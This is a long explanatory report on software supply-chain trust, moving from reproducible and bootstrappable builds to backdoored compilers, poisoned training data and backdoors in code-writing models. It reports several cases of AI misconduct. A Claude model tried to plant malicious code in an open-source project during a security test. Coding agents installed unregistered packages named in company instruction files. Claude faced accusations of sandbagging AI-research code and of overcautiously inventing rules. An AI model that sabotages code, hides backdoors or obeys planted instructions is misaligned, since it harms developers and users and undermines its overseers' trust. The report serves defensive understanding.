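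Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, wrote in August that PyPI, Python's package registry, still had no defined way to do reproducible builds. Cannon thinks PyPI could have one without extra work for package publishers. It would require a record of the software used in each build. That record would help even if nobody repeated the build exactly, because users could check whether a tool known to be compromised had been used.

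Until more packages are reproducible, Wheeler suggests looking for semantically equivalent builds, which may differ in dates or a few extra files but not in anything that should change how the program behaves. This is a weaker check because someone has to decide which differences are harmless, but it is much easier to use with npm and PyPI, where users can't make a package's developers change how they build it.

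### Building from a tiny seed

Independent rebuilds can all contain the same backdoor if they use the same compromised tool. Malka, Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this on NixOS, a version of Linux, in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026). Building NixOS from source requires a bootstrap seed, a set of about twenty existing executables that includes a C compiler. The researchers altered only strip, a tool in the seed that removes unneeded information from finished programs, and left the compiler unchanged.

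The altered tool passed a harmless marker to later copies of itself, although their source code was clean. Of the 3,791 programs that the researchers could test from the command line, 3,790 displayed the marker. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip the strip tool. Every program still built successfully, and none of the system's functional tests failed.

Malka and colleagues explain that anyone who repeated the build from the same seed would get bit-for-bit identical infected programs. DDC would also miss the attack if the tester changed only the compiler and used the altered strip tool throughout. This doesn't contradict Wheeler's proof, which assumes that everything involved in the test, including tools such as strip, is trustworthy. A tester who used a different system with a clean strip tool could detect the change.

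The attacker has to get an altered program into the seed, for example by breaking into the system that publishes it or persuading the maintainers to accept a new version. A much smaller seed makes this harder. In a bootstrappable build, developers start with a program so small that a person can check every byte. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool from readable source code, use that tool to build the next, and so on until they have a full compiler.

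GNU Guix, another Linux system, has had a bootstrap of this kind since 2023. Malka and colleagues report that its seed is only a few hundred bytes, too small to contain a ready-made compiler or strip tool. The small tools still need an operating system to run on, and the builder-hex0 project is working on this dependency. According to Wheeler, its developers can now build a basic operating system from a similarly tiny seed and use it to build a C compiler.

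The Go project takes a less ambitious approach, in which each version of the compiler can be built from an earlier one, so no version has to compile itself. Anyone can start with Go 1.4, which was written in C, and build every later version in turn. Cox concludes that a backdoor could not hide anywhere in this chain without appearing in source code. But the person who builds Go 1.4 still needs a trustworthy C compiler, so the need for trust moves from Go's tools to C's.

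A small seed doesn't remove the need for review either, because somebody has to read the source code of every tool between the seed and the finished compiler. But reviewers no longer have to accept a large executable that they can't realistically inspect.

None of these checks covers the processor. Gabriel Somlo built a Linux computer on a reprogrammable chip, using an open processor design, partly to address this problem. In 2020 it ran at about 65 megahertz, which is far slower than an ordinary computer but usable with patience. The chip's manufacturer could still have tampered with it, but would have known less about how the buyer planned to use it.

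## How trusting a model compares with trusting a compiler

A developer who regenerates a library relies on a model to turn a request into source code, and then on a compiler to turn the source code into an executable. Researchers have spent fifty years studying how someone could hide a backdoor in a compiler and how to find it. Some of their findings also apply to models, but their best test for backdoors does not.

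### What models and compilers share

Models and compilers both stand between what a programmer wants and what the computer runs. Both also have so many users that one compromised copy can affect programs by unrelated developers, as happened with XcodeGhost.

A compiler or a model could also insert harmful code only in selected cases. Thompson's compiler altered only the login program and the compiler itself, so testing it on other programs would not have revealed the changes. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) argues that an attacker could train a model to write harmful code only when a request contains certain cues. The company that runs a hosted model also knows which customer sent each request, while a compiler on the developer's own computer usually receives only the code.

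A forum post, *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, argues that a model's weights carry out procedures as other software does, although they consist of numbers rather than commands. Anyone who can change the weights could therefore add a backdoor, even if the developer trained the model well.

Programmers already rely on a few compiler suppliers, since most C programs go through GCC, Clang or Microsoft's compiler. Anyone can read the source code of GCC and Clang, and their contributors work for many different companies. But most of the strongest AI models belong to single companies that publish neither the weights nor the training data.

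A compiler contains a backdoor only if somebody put one there, whereas a model can do harm that nobody planned. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project during a July 2026 security test with its misuse filters switched off. The report says that a maintainer refused the code and that Anthropic plans its own assessment.

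### Four differences

| | Compiler | Model | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | An executable that few people can read | Source code | The defender |
| Same input, run again | Usually the same output | Usually different output | Mostly the attacker |
| What counts as correct | The language's rules settle most questions | The request leaves many choices open | The attacker |
| Where the tool came from | Source code that people can read and recompile | A training run on an enormous amount of text | The attacker |

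Thompson's attack worked because nobody could find the backdoor by reading source code. That trick isn't available to a model, because anything harmful it puts in a regenerated library has to be in text that a programmer can read. A review of that text also remains valid until someone edits the file, whereas a compiler runs again for every build and could add a backdoor to a program that was clean last week.

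Someone still has to review the code, and models write it much faster than people can read it. McDanel also warns that people might dismiss a deliberate backdoor as a hallucination (a model's confident error) or as poor code. Tests by Wu and colleagues showed that models often leave out security checks, so a missing check in a regenerated library would surprise nobody and wouldn't show whether the omission was deliberate.

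Repair is harder than with a compiler because the files a model writes stay the same until someone changes them, which is also why a review of them lasts. Rebuilding with a clean compiler repairs a program, but switching to a clean model doesn't change the files a compromised one has already written. Their owners would have to find those files, which is difficult if nobody recorded which model wrote what, and then review or regenerate each one.

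A model's output varies because the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it usually picks among the likely ones at random. This gives defenders one small advantage, since they can generate several versions of a library and look for differences. But this comparison can miss a consistent fault, such as the invented package names that came back in every repeat.

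A C compiler has to preserve the meaning that the rules of C give to a program, but no such rules define what a request to a model means. If a developer asks for a function that pads text to ten characters, one version may return a twelve-character text unchanged and another may cut off the last two characters, and both fit the request. Regeneration leaves less room for such choices than most requests do, because a developer can run the reference library to see how it handles such cases. The library is an incomplete guide, though, as the caching rule that vinext missed shows, and it may itself be wrong or malicious.

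A model's weights have no equivalent of a compiler's source code. The closest thing is the training data, software and settings. Some developers publish all of these, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models, but the data contains far more text than anyone could read, and no passage in it corresponds to a particular weight. A reader who found nothing suspicious in it would still not know how the model behaves.

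Examining the weights directly can't make up for this either. McDanel says experts can find a compiler backdoor in its machine instructions, which follow fixed logic, but considers the same kind of inspection infeasible for a large model at present. The forum post cites a 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, who proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker could give certain models a backdoor that is practically impossible to find even with full access to the weights. The proof for full access covers much simpler models than those that write code, so it suggests a risk for Claude or GPT but doesn't prove one.

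### Why diverse double-compiling does not carry over

DDC is powerful because it predicts an exact result, so a single wrong bit means that something is wrong.

To apply the same procedure to a model, a tester would need its complete training data and software, and would have to repeat the training on a separate system and compare the two sets of weights. For the strongest models this would be very expensive, and the weights would almost certainly differ even without tampering, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. The weights would differ because computers round the results of arithmetic and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, which creates tiny discrepancies that build up over a training run.

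Developers could make training exactly repeatable, though it would be slower. If repeating the training then produced the same weights, that would prove the weights came from the stated data, but not that the data was harmless. People can't review everything a model learned from, whereas reviewing a compiler's source code is a large but feasible job.

Comparing two models' outputs doesn't restore the exact test either, because two sound models will write the same library differently, just as two programmers would. Reviewers can only compare how the two versions behave. That can expose many mistakes, but it covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, and a backdoor is designed to stay inactive on those. McDanel suggests a looser check in which several models score one another's code.

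Models can meet a more modest goal, the equivalent of a reproducible build. Someone who runs downloaded weights can turn off random sampling and, by carefully controlling the hardware and software, get the same text from the same request each time. If the developer of a regenerated library published the request and the rest of the model's input, other people could rerun the model and confirm that it produced the file and that nobody had altered it afterwards. This check would catch tampering with the file but not a backdoor in the model.

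### A C compiler written by Claude

A model can help people use DDC on a compiler, though nobody can use DDC on the model itself. In early 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on a new C compiler. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access, and the compiler uses no library except Rust's standard one. It can build a working Linux for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

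Carlini still used GCC to find bugs in Claude's compiler. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they got stuck because they all hit the same bug and kept overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini had GCC compile most of Linux's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the result failed to run, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and further rounds narrowed it down. This let each agent look for a different bug.

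The finished compiler also calls GCC to produce a small piece of 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Claude's own version of that code was over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte limit. For the demonstration, Carlini used GCC's assembler, which turns a compiler's written instructions into machine code, and its linker, which joins the pieces into one program. Claude's versions of these tools still had bugs.

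Whether this compiler could act as the second compiler in DDC depends on Wheeler's definition of independence, which allows the two compilers to have things in common as long as they don't share a backdoor that affects the test.

Suppose an existing C compiler's executable contains a backdoor like Thompson's. Claude very probably read the source code of GCC and other compilers in training, but that would not pass the backdoor on, because such a backdoor is missing from the source code. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, by an experienced compiler writer, reports that searches for some of the comments in Claude's compiler found no matches elsewhere, and describes its style as unlike a human compiler writer's. Using GCC to narrow down bugs was no obvious route for a backdoor either, because the agents learned which files their compiler had got wrong and didn't copy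 GCC's output into it.

The assembler and linker are a bigger problem. If the tester used the same copies as the suspect compiler's developers, a backdoor in those tools could affect both sides of the comparison, as the altered strip tool did in the NixOS experiment, so the tester would need copies from another source. Rust's compiler, which translates Claude's compiler into an executable, also becomes part of the test.

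With a separate assembler and linker, Claude's compiler could reasonably count as independent in Wheeler's sense. Its main faults matter little for DDC. It produces slow programs, but DDC allows for a slow compiler. Shape of Code found that it accepts many programs that break the rules of C, but the source code of a working compiler should not break them. Its inability to compile C++ is a more serious limit, because recent versions of GCC use C++. A tester would have to start with an old version of GCC or choose a smaller compiler such as tcc, and nobody appears to have tried either.

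Writing a secret compiler for the test, as Wheeler suggested, used to take rare skills and a lot of time, but by Carlini's figures it now costs about $20,000. The tester has to trust that the model didn't reproduce the suspect compiler's backdoor. That requires little trust, because anyone who arranged it would have to both know about the backdoor and control the model.

In everyday use, however, a team that had Claude regenerate its libraries and then built them with Claude's compiler would depend on the same model for both translations. Carlini doesn't recommend Claude's compiler as a replacement for a real one. He used to test companies' security for a living, and he worries about programmers deploying software they have never personally verified.

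### Who can change what a model writes

A compiler's output depends on whoever wrote, built and delivered the compiler. More parties can influence a model's output, some long before the developer makes a request and others during it.

| Who | What they can change | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of training data, including anyone who publishes code online | What the model learns | Very little, unless the developer publishes the data |
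| The model's developer | The choice of data, the training and the final weights | How the model behaves in tests |
| The host of downloaded weights | The files that users receive | Whether they match the developer's published fingerprint or signature |
| The inference provider, which runs the model for its customers | Which model answers, what hidden instructions it gets and what text comes back | Very little |
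| Whoever controls the agent's tools and the pages it reads | What the agent reads, runs and installs | The agent's logs and the changes it made |

One company may appear in several rows. For example, Anthropic trains Claude and also runs it for customers. But a customer who uses Claude through another company's cloud service relies on that company too.

The last row matters for regeneration because an agent that is supposed to remove outside packages can also install new ones. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes an Israeli startup's study of 6,214 websites belonging to defense contractors and other large companies. Many of these sites publish files of instructions for AI agents. On 120 of the sites, about 2%, the files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

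The researchers registered a few of these names and published packages that only reported back when someone ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were among the agents involved. Unlike the invented package names in earlier studies, these names came from the companies' own documentation, so a model that never invented a name would still have been at risk. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says that agents treat such documentation as true and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

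The regenerated library won't necessarily contain an outside package, and a developer can easily check by reading its list of imports. But a malicious package can still run on the developer's computer while the agent is working, and it could then alter the library or steal the password for publishing it. Lexo ran suspicious packages in an isolated environment for this reason, and an agent that regenerates a library needs similar isolation.

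### Hosted and downloaded models

A provider can at any time replace a hosted model or change the hidden instructions that go with every request. Customers usually can't confirm which weights produced a particular answer. But a provider that finds a fault can fix it for everyone at once.

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, works more like a pinned dependency. The user can record the file's hash and later check that the model hasn't changed. Nobody else learns what the user is building, and outside researchers can experiment on exactly the same weights. But if someone discovers a backdoor, every copy keeps it until its owner hears about it and replaces the model. Anyone can also modify the weights and publish them under another name.

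Where a model is hosted therefore mainly affects who can interfere with it after training. The user still doesn't know what training left in the weights. A company worried about tampering during a particular job is better off running downloaded weights on its own computers, provided that it got them from a reliable host and keeps those computers secure. A company worried about the developer gains less from doing so, although it benefits from any faults that outside researchers find.

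### Signatures and training records

Signing is the most mature protection against a dishonest host. With a digital signature, a user can check that weights came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed them since. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a free tool for signing models. But a signature can't show that a model is harmless, just as valid provenance did not make the first ChainDrop packages safe. Customers of a hosted model don't receive the weights, so they can't check their signature.

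Records of how models are trained are much less developed. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the Cambridge University security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains how much such records would have to cover. The researchers showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor into a machine-learning model while preparing it to run. They had shown earlier that someone could subvert a model just by changing the order of its training data. They conclude that users need to know where a model came from, what software compiled it, what data it was trained on and in what order.

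A complete record of a model's training data would help most after researchers discovered that a dataset had been poisoned. Users could then look up which models were trained on it, much as they can use a software bill of materials (SBOM) to find which programs contain Log4j. To create such a record, the developers of the strongest models would have to reveal far more about their data than they do now, or at least let a trusted outsider inspect it.

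### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Without such records, buyers mostly judge a model by its supplier. Two American disputes in late 2026 were mainly about that judgment, and one involved a supplier that was open about what it had built into its model.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

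On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied partly on Anthropic's acknowledgment that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from carrying out government users' requests. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. The majority found that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt whether Claude would work as the Pentagon needed.

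Anthropic had told the court that it has no "kill switch". Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company can't see how the military uses it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon can test each model beforehand. This is a strong answer to the fear that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but a weaker one to the court's point about restrictions, because whatever Anthropic trained into the weights stays there after the company loses access. Tests should reveal most open restrictions, since Claude refuses, but they are much less reliable for finding behaviour that someone has tried to hide.

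The judges divided over whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law behind the decision covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that "manipulate" needs no hostile motive, so Anthropic's conduct matters regardless of its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as a defence against deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, supports her reading and argues that the ruling turns a law against foreign espionage into a possible way to pressure suppliers.

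In August, a federal judge in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, calling it unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic. In October, the company asked the appeals court to reconsider. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

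Henderson's distinction is more useful for someone judging a regenerated library. If a model refuses to write a library, the developer notices at once and can use another model or keep the original, whereas a backdoor would arrive in code that seems to work. The majority's broader definition makes more sense for a military that depends on the model during an operation, when a refusal could do as much damage as sabotage.

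### Chinese open-weight models

The other dispute concerns models that American companies download from China. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation, using Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples. Anysphere makes Cursor, a popular coding tool, so the committees' concerns extend to tools that write software.

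The committees argue that a company that adopts a model also takes on the influence of the people who trained it, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They also warn that these models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove than equipment, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

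The companies had practical reasons for choosing Chinese models. The committees themselves found that these models are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the best in performance, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, and Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US-based infrastructure. Airbnb therefore doesn't have to send Alibaba its data, and Alibaba can't change the models Airbnb has already downloaded.

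This defence has the same weakness as Anthropic's point about the kill switch, since moving the weights to an American server doesn't change them. But the committees' warning about undetected behaviour applies to American models as well, because nobody can read their weights either. Suppliers differ in whether they have a reason to cause harm, or a government that could force them to. Examining the code a model writes can't settle that, because it is a judgment about companies and governments. Outsiders can at least experiment freely on Qwen's weights, which they can't do with Claude's or GPT's.

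The committees also write that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and copy their abilities. If so, an American model and a Chinese one may share more mistakes than their separate origins suggest, which would make each less useful for checking the other.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the committees' 12 recommendations, including a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which would record the models inside a product. Such a record could identify the model that wrote a regenerated library, so the library's owner would know what to review if someone later found a fault in that model.

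The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Like the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, this would reduce the number of suppliers the affected organisations have to trust, but it would also leave them fewer independent models for checking code that another model wrote. The proposed American open-weight program could give them an additional independent model.

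## Poisoned training data and its path into generated code

An honest supplier can still sell a compromised model, because strangers wrote most of the text the model learned from. Training-data poisoning means placing material in that text to change how the trained model behaves. For an attacker to get a backdoor into a regenerated library this way, the material has to enter training, change the model and survive the later stages of training. The change then has to show up when a developer asks for a library, and the resulting code has to get through review into a product. Researchers have demonstrated several of these steps, but separately, on different models, and often with harmless behaviour such as answering in German.

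### Getting material into training

Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, uses text collected largely from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page or a code repository, so an attacker needs no special access to try to poison this text. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text used in pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) equates this to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training collection. Neither estimate shows that planted text has reached a commercial model, and outsiders could hardly check without access to the model's training data.

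Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Outside contractors often supply these examples, so an attacker could try to infiltrate a contractor. Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less. Someone who republishes an altered open-weight model needs neither route, because they can change the weights directly.

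Training data can pass a developer's screen and still do harm. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers don't want. The data also had to pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the screen, and it succeeded given enough attempts. An outside attacker would not normally get that practice, the screen is only one of several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models.

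Some newer screens try to predict how a training example will affect the model rather than judge how the example looks. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calculates how each example would change the model's weights and looks for changes that resemble those behind unsafe behaviour. On a set of insecure code known to make models misbehave, it scored up to 0.865, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to predict whether training on many similar examples would push a model towards misalignment.

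Both methods are for fine-tuning data, and pretraining collections are far larger. Suppose a pretraining collection contains 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a screen wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. It will flag about 260,000 clean documents. The developer could discard every flagged document without losing much data, but couldn't tell from the flags whether anyone had tried to poison the model.

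### Changing the model

Researchers used to measure poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controlled. By that measure, large models looked safer, because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

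The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The share was 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter models trained on the standard amount of data, about 20 times as high, and the attack worked about equally well. So an attacker doesn't seem to need more documents as models grow, at least up to this size.

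The poisoned models produced gibberish, not vulnerable code, when a hidden condition was met, and wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. In further experiments, they made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German and fine-tuned two chat models to comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

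Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned data. Inserting a backdoor into a regenerated library is more complicated than producing gibberish, since the model has to recognise a suitable task and then write code that works apart from the hidden flaw. Their largest model was also small compared with DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which has 671 billion parameters, about fifty times as many.

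Experiments that did produce vulnerable code gave the attacker more control. In early experiments, researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data of code-completion models, which finish code that a programmer has begun. Schneier (2024), in *Subverting LLM Coders*, drew attention to one such attack, CodeBreaker, in which both the poisoned examples and the vulnerable suggestions could evade strong detection tools. Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, quoted a developer who had spent a weekend training BadSeek, an open-weight model that puts backdoors into some of the code it writes. Because the developer decided exactly what BadSeek learned in that extra training, the model is good evidence of what a dishonest publisher of weights could do, but not of what someone could achieve by posting text on the web.

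| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | Models | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 250 or 500 documents | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish |
| Souly and colleagues, continued pretraining | Part of the data | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Switching to German |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Part of the data | Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Complying with harmful requests |
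| CodeBreaker | Part of the fine-tuning data | Code-completion models | Vulnerable code |
| BadSeek | All the extra training | One open-weight model | Backdoors in code |

None of these experiments made a model write vulnerable code by poisoning only a few hundred pretraining documents. That would be the closest to a realistic attack on a coding model through the public web.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can make the poison take effect instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 examples meant to make it answer in German under a hidden condition, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of a similar kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time under that condition and never in the comparison tests. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have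 this effect.

The researchers' explanation is that a model can't learn a condition from examples where it always holds, and the clean examples supply the contrast. The effect was smaller for more harmful behaviour. In another experiment, misaligned answers rose from about 7%, close to the untrained model's rate, to 16%. A developer therefore can't clear a suspicious dataset by training a test model on it alone. But the experiments used small models fine-tuned on data the researchers built for the purpose, so they don't show that clean data usually makes poisoning worse.

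### Surviving later training

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which could remove whatever an attacker planted. Souly and colleagues gave more clean pretraining data to models with a backdoor that switches their output to German, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data with clean data, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern. They did not put their poisoned models through realistic later training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

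Earlier studies had left the question open. Souly and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors planted during pretraining, which made models output gibberish, survived two common kinds of later training. But the models in that study had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had been trained on less data than is usual for their size.

The best-known study of persistence, "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), trained models to be secretly malicious and found that some of the deception survived the researchers' best efforts at safety training, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. One of the behaviours was writing exploitable code under a hidden condition, which makes this the persistence study closest to the danger for a regenerated library. But the researchers trained the behaviour in directly, after pretraining, so they had far more control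 than someone who plants web pages. Three months later, Anthropic's researchers reported that simple measurements of such a model's internal activity could reveal when it was about to misbehave.

Misbehaviour that affects everything a model does seems to be easier to remove than a backdoor. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models on bad examples until they became broadly misaligned. With 6,000 examples, the share of bad ones needed was between 25% and 75%, far more than in the pretraining attack. Training a misaligned model on correct health information for 35 steps then reduced its misaligned answers to 0.5%. Ordinary tests also expose broad misalignment, so the developer knows there is something to remove, but they don't reveal a backdoor that stays inactive during testing.

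Audits before release have the same difficulty. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person and an automated auditing agent examined five models. They correctly identified the three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. But those three had not learned to hide the sabotage. The result suggests that an audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company, but it is much less reassuring about one with a narrow backdoor.

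### Reaching a coding task

The clearest public evidence that unrelated wording can change the security of a model's code comes from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model that nobody is known to have poisoned. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only a short description of who the code was for. Some descriptions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, but none were relevant to the task.

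Without any such description, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The increase is about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%.

CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of the description and ran every task five times with each, for a total of 250 answers per version. The Tibet figure therefore represents 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 without a description. With so many versions, a few differences of that size could arise by chance. The finding is more convincing because several related subjects, including the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, also led to significantly less secure code.

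A language model graded the answers, which adds some uncertainty. CrowdStrike compared the model's verdicts with a person's on 85 answers and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference between descriptions, but a grader influenced by the same political words could create a false one.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its written reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without an outside filter, so this behaviour came from the weights.

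A refusal is an inconvenience for a team regenerating a library, but a higher rate of flaws is easy to miss, because nobody could tell a 19% rate from a 27% rate by reading a single file. Some agents receive a description of the company and its product with every request, so irrelevant details could reach the model without the developer thinking about them. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding agent in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks may leave out whatever affects it.

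### Effect and intent

CrowdStrike measured a difference in R1's code but could not determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which might then have affected its code as well as its opinions.

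This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour more broadly. In the original experiments, which Owain Evans describes in his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, models trained to write insecure code without being asked for it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the requests gave a reason for wanting it. CrowdStrike suggests the reverse for R1, that political training made its code worse, but didn't test this. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists the case as an AI incident because such code could cause harm if someone used it, regardless of why R1 writes it.

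A dispute about Claude in November 2026 showed how easily people take faulty code for sabotage. Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026) traces it to Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur who accused Claude of disrupting AI research at every stage. Another developer then checked code that Claude had written for training an image model. The code ignored an explicit instruction and repeated the same calculations at every step, which made training much slower. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that the complaints also covered other kinds of work.

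One experiment offers little support for the accusation once an error is corrected. Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, told Claude that its code would train a new model and that no person would review it. Claude then took 42% longer and produced 25% fewer programs that ran faster than a standard tool, but Du had overlooked a time limit. In a corrected test with 36 tasks, the gap shrank to 7%, which could easily be chance, and Claude had written about a quarter more code when it expected no review.

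Some users had also got Claude to confess. The software founder Drew Breunig replied that a model will nearly always apologise to a user who accuses it, even if its original choice was good. Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anything. It attributed some of the complaints to overcaution, in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and follows them too rigidly.

Anthropic has admitted that for the first two days after it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately reduced the quality of some answers about AI research without telling the users who received them. It apologised on 10 June and replaced the hidden limits with visible notices. The case shows that a provider can make a hosted model's work worse without telling its customers, although it did not involve poisoned data. When Anthropic released the later Fable 5.2, it announced that it had limited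 some of the model's AI-research skills during training.

### Getting past review

A backdoor that reaches the generated code still has to get past the developer's tests and any review. Reviewers catch some malicious code. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, for example, a maintainer rejected code submitted by Claude Mythos 5. But that code came from an unknown contributor to someone else's project, a situation in which maintainers expect to be careful. A developer who asked a model for a library and sees it pass the original's tests has less reason to be suspicious.

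CodeBreaker included a study with human users, but neither it nor the other studies discussed here followed poisoned code through a company's review and into a released product, so how often review would miss such code is unknown. A planted flaw would be more likely to get through if it looked like an accidentally missing security check, a common flaw in model-written code. But a reviewer who fixes every missing check would remove it without having to work out whether it was deliberate.

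### From one model to the next

Some of the text used to train models now comes from other models. People publish generated code, which can end up in later training data. Model developers also train on generated text deliberately. Treutlein and colleagues write that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data for later ones, write research code and help assess whether new models are safe.

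An ordinary flaw in generated code can spread this way as visible text, much as the file server flaw spread from programming forums to earlier models. Screening for vulnerable code would remove some of this flawed code.

Subliminal learning is harder to screen for, because the trait being passed on doesn't appear in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those lists, sometimes showed a preference for cats too. Researchers have since found the effect in several GPT, Qwen and Gemma models. According to Anthropic's summary of the original work, a misaligned model's written reasoning can pass on misalignment even when it looks harmless.

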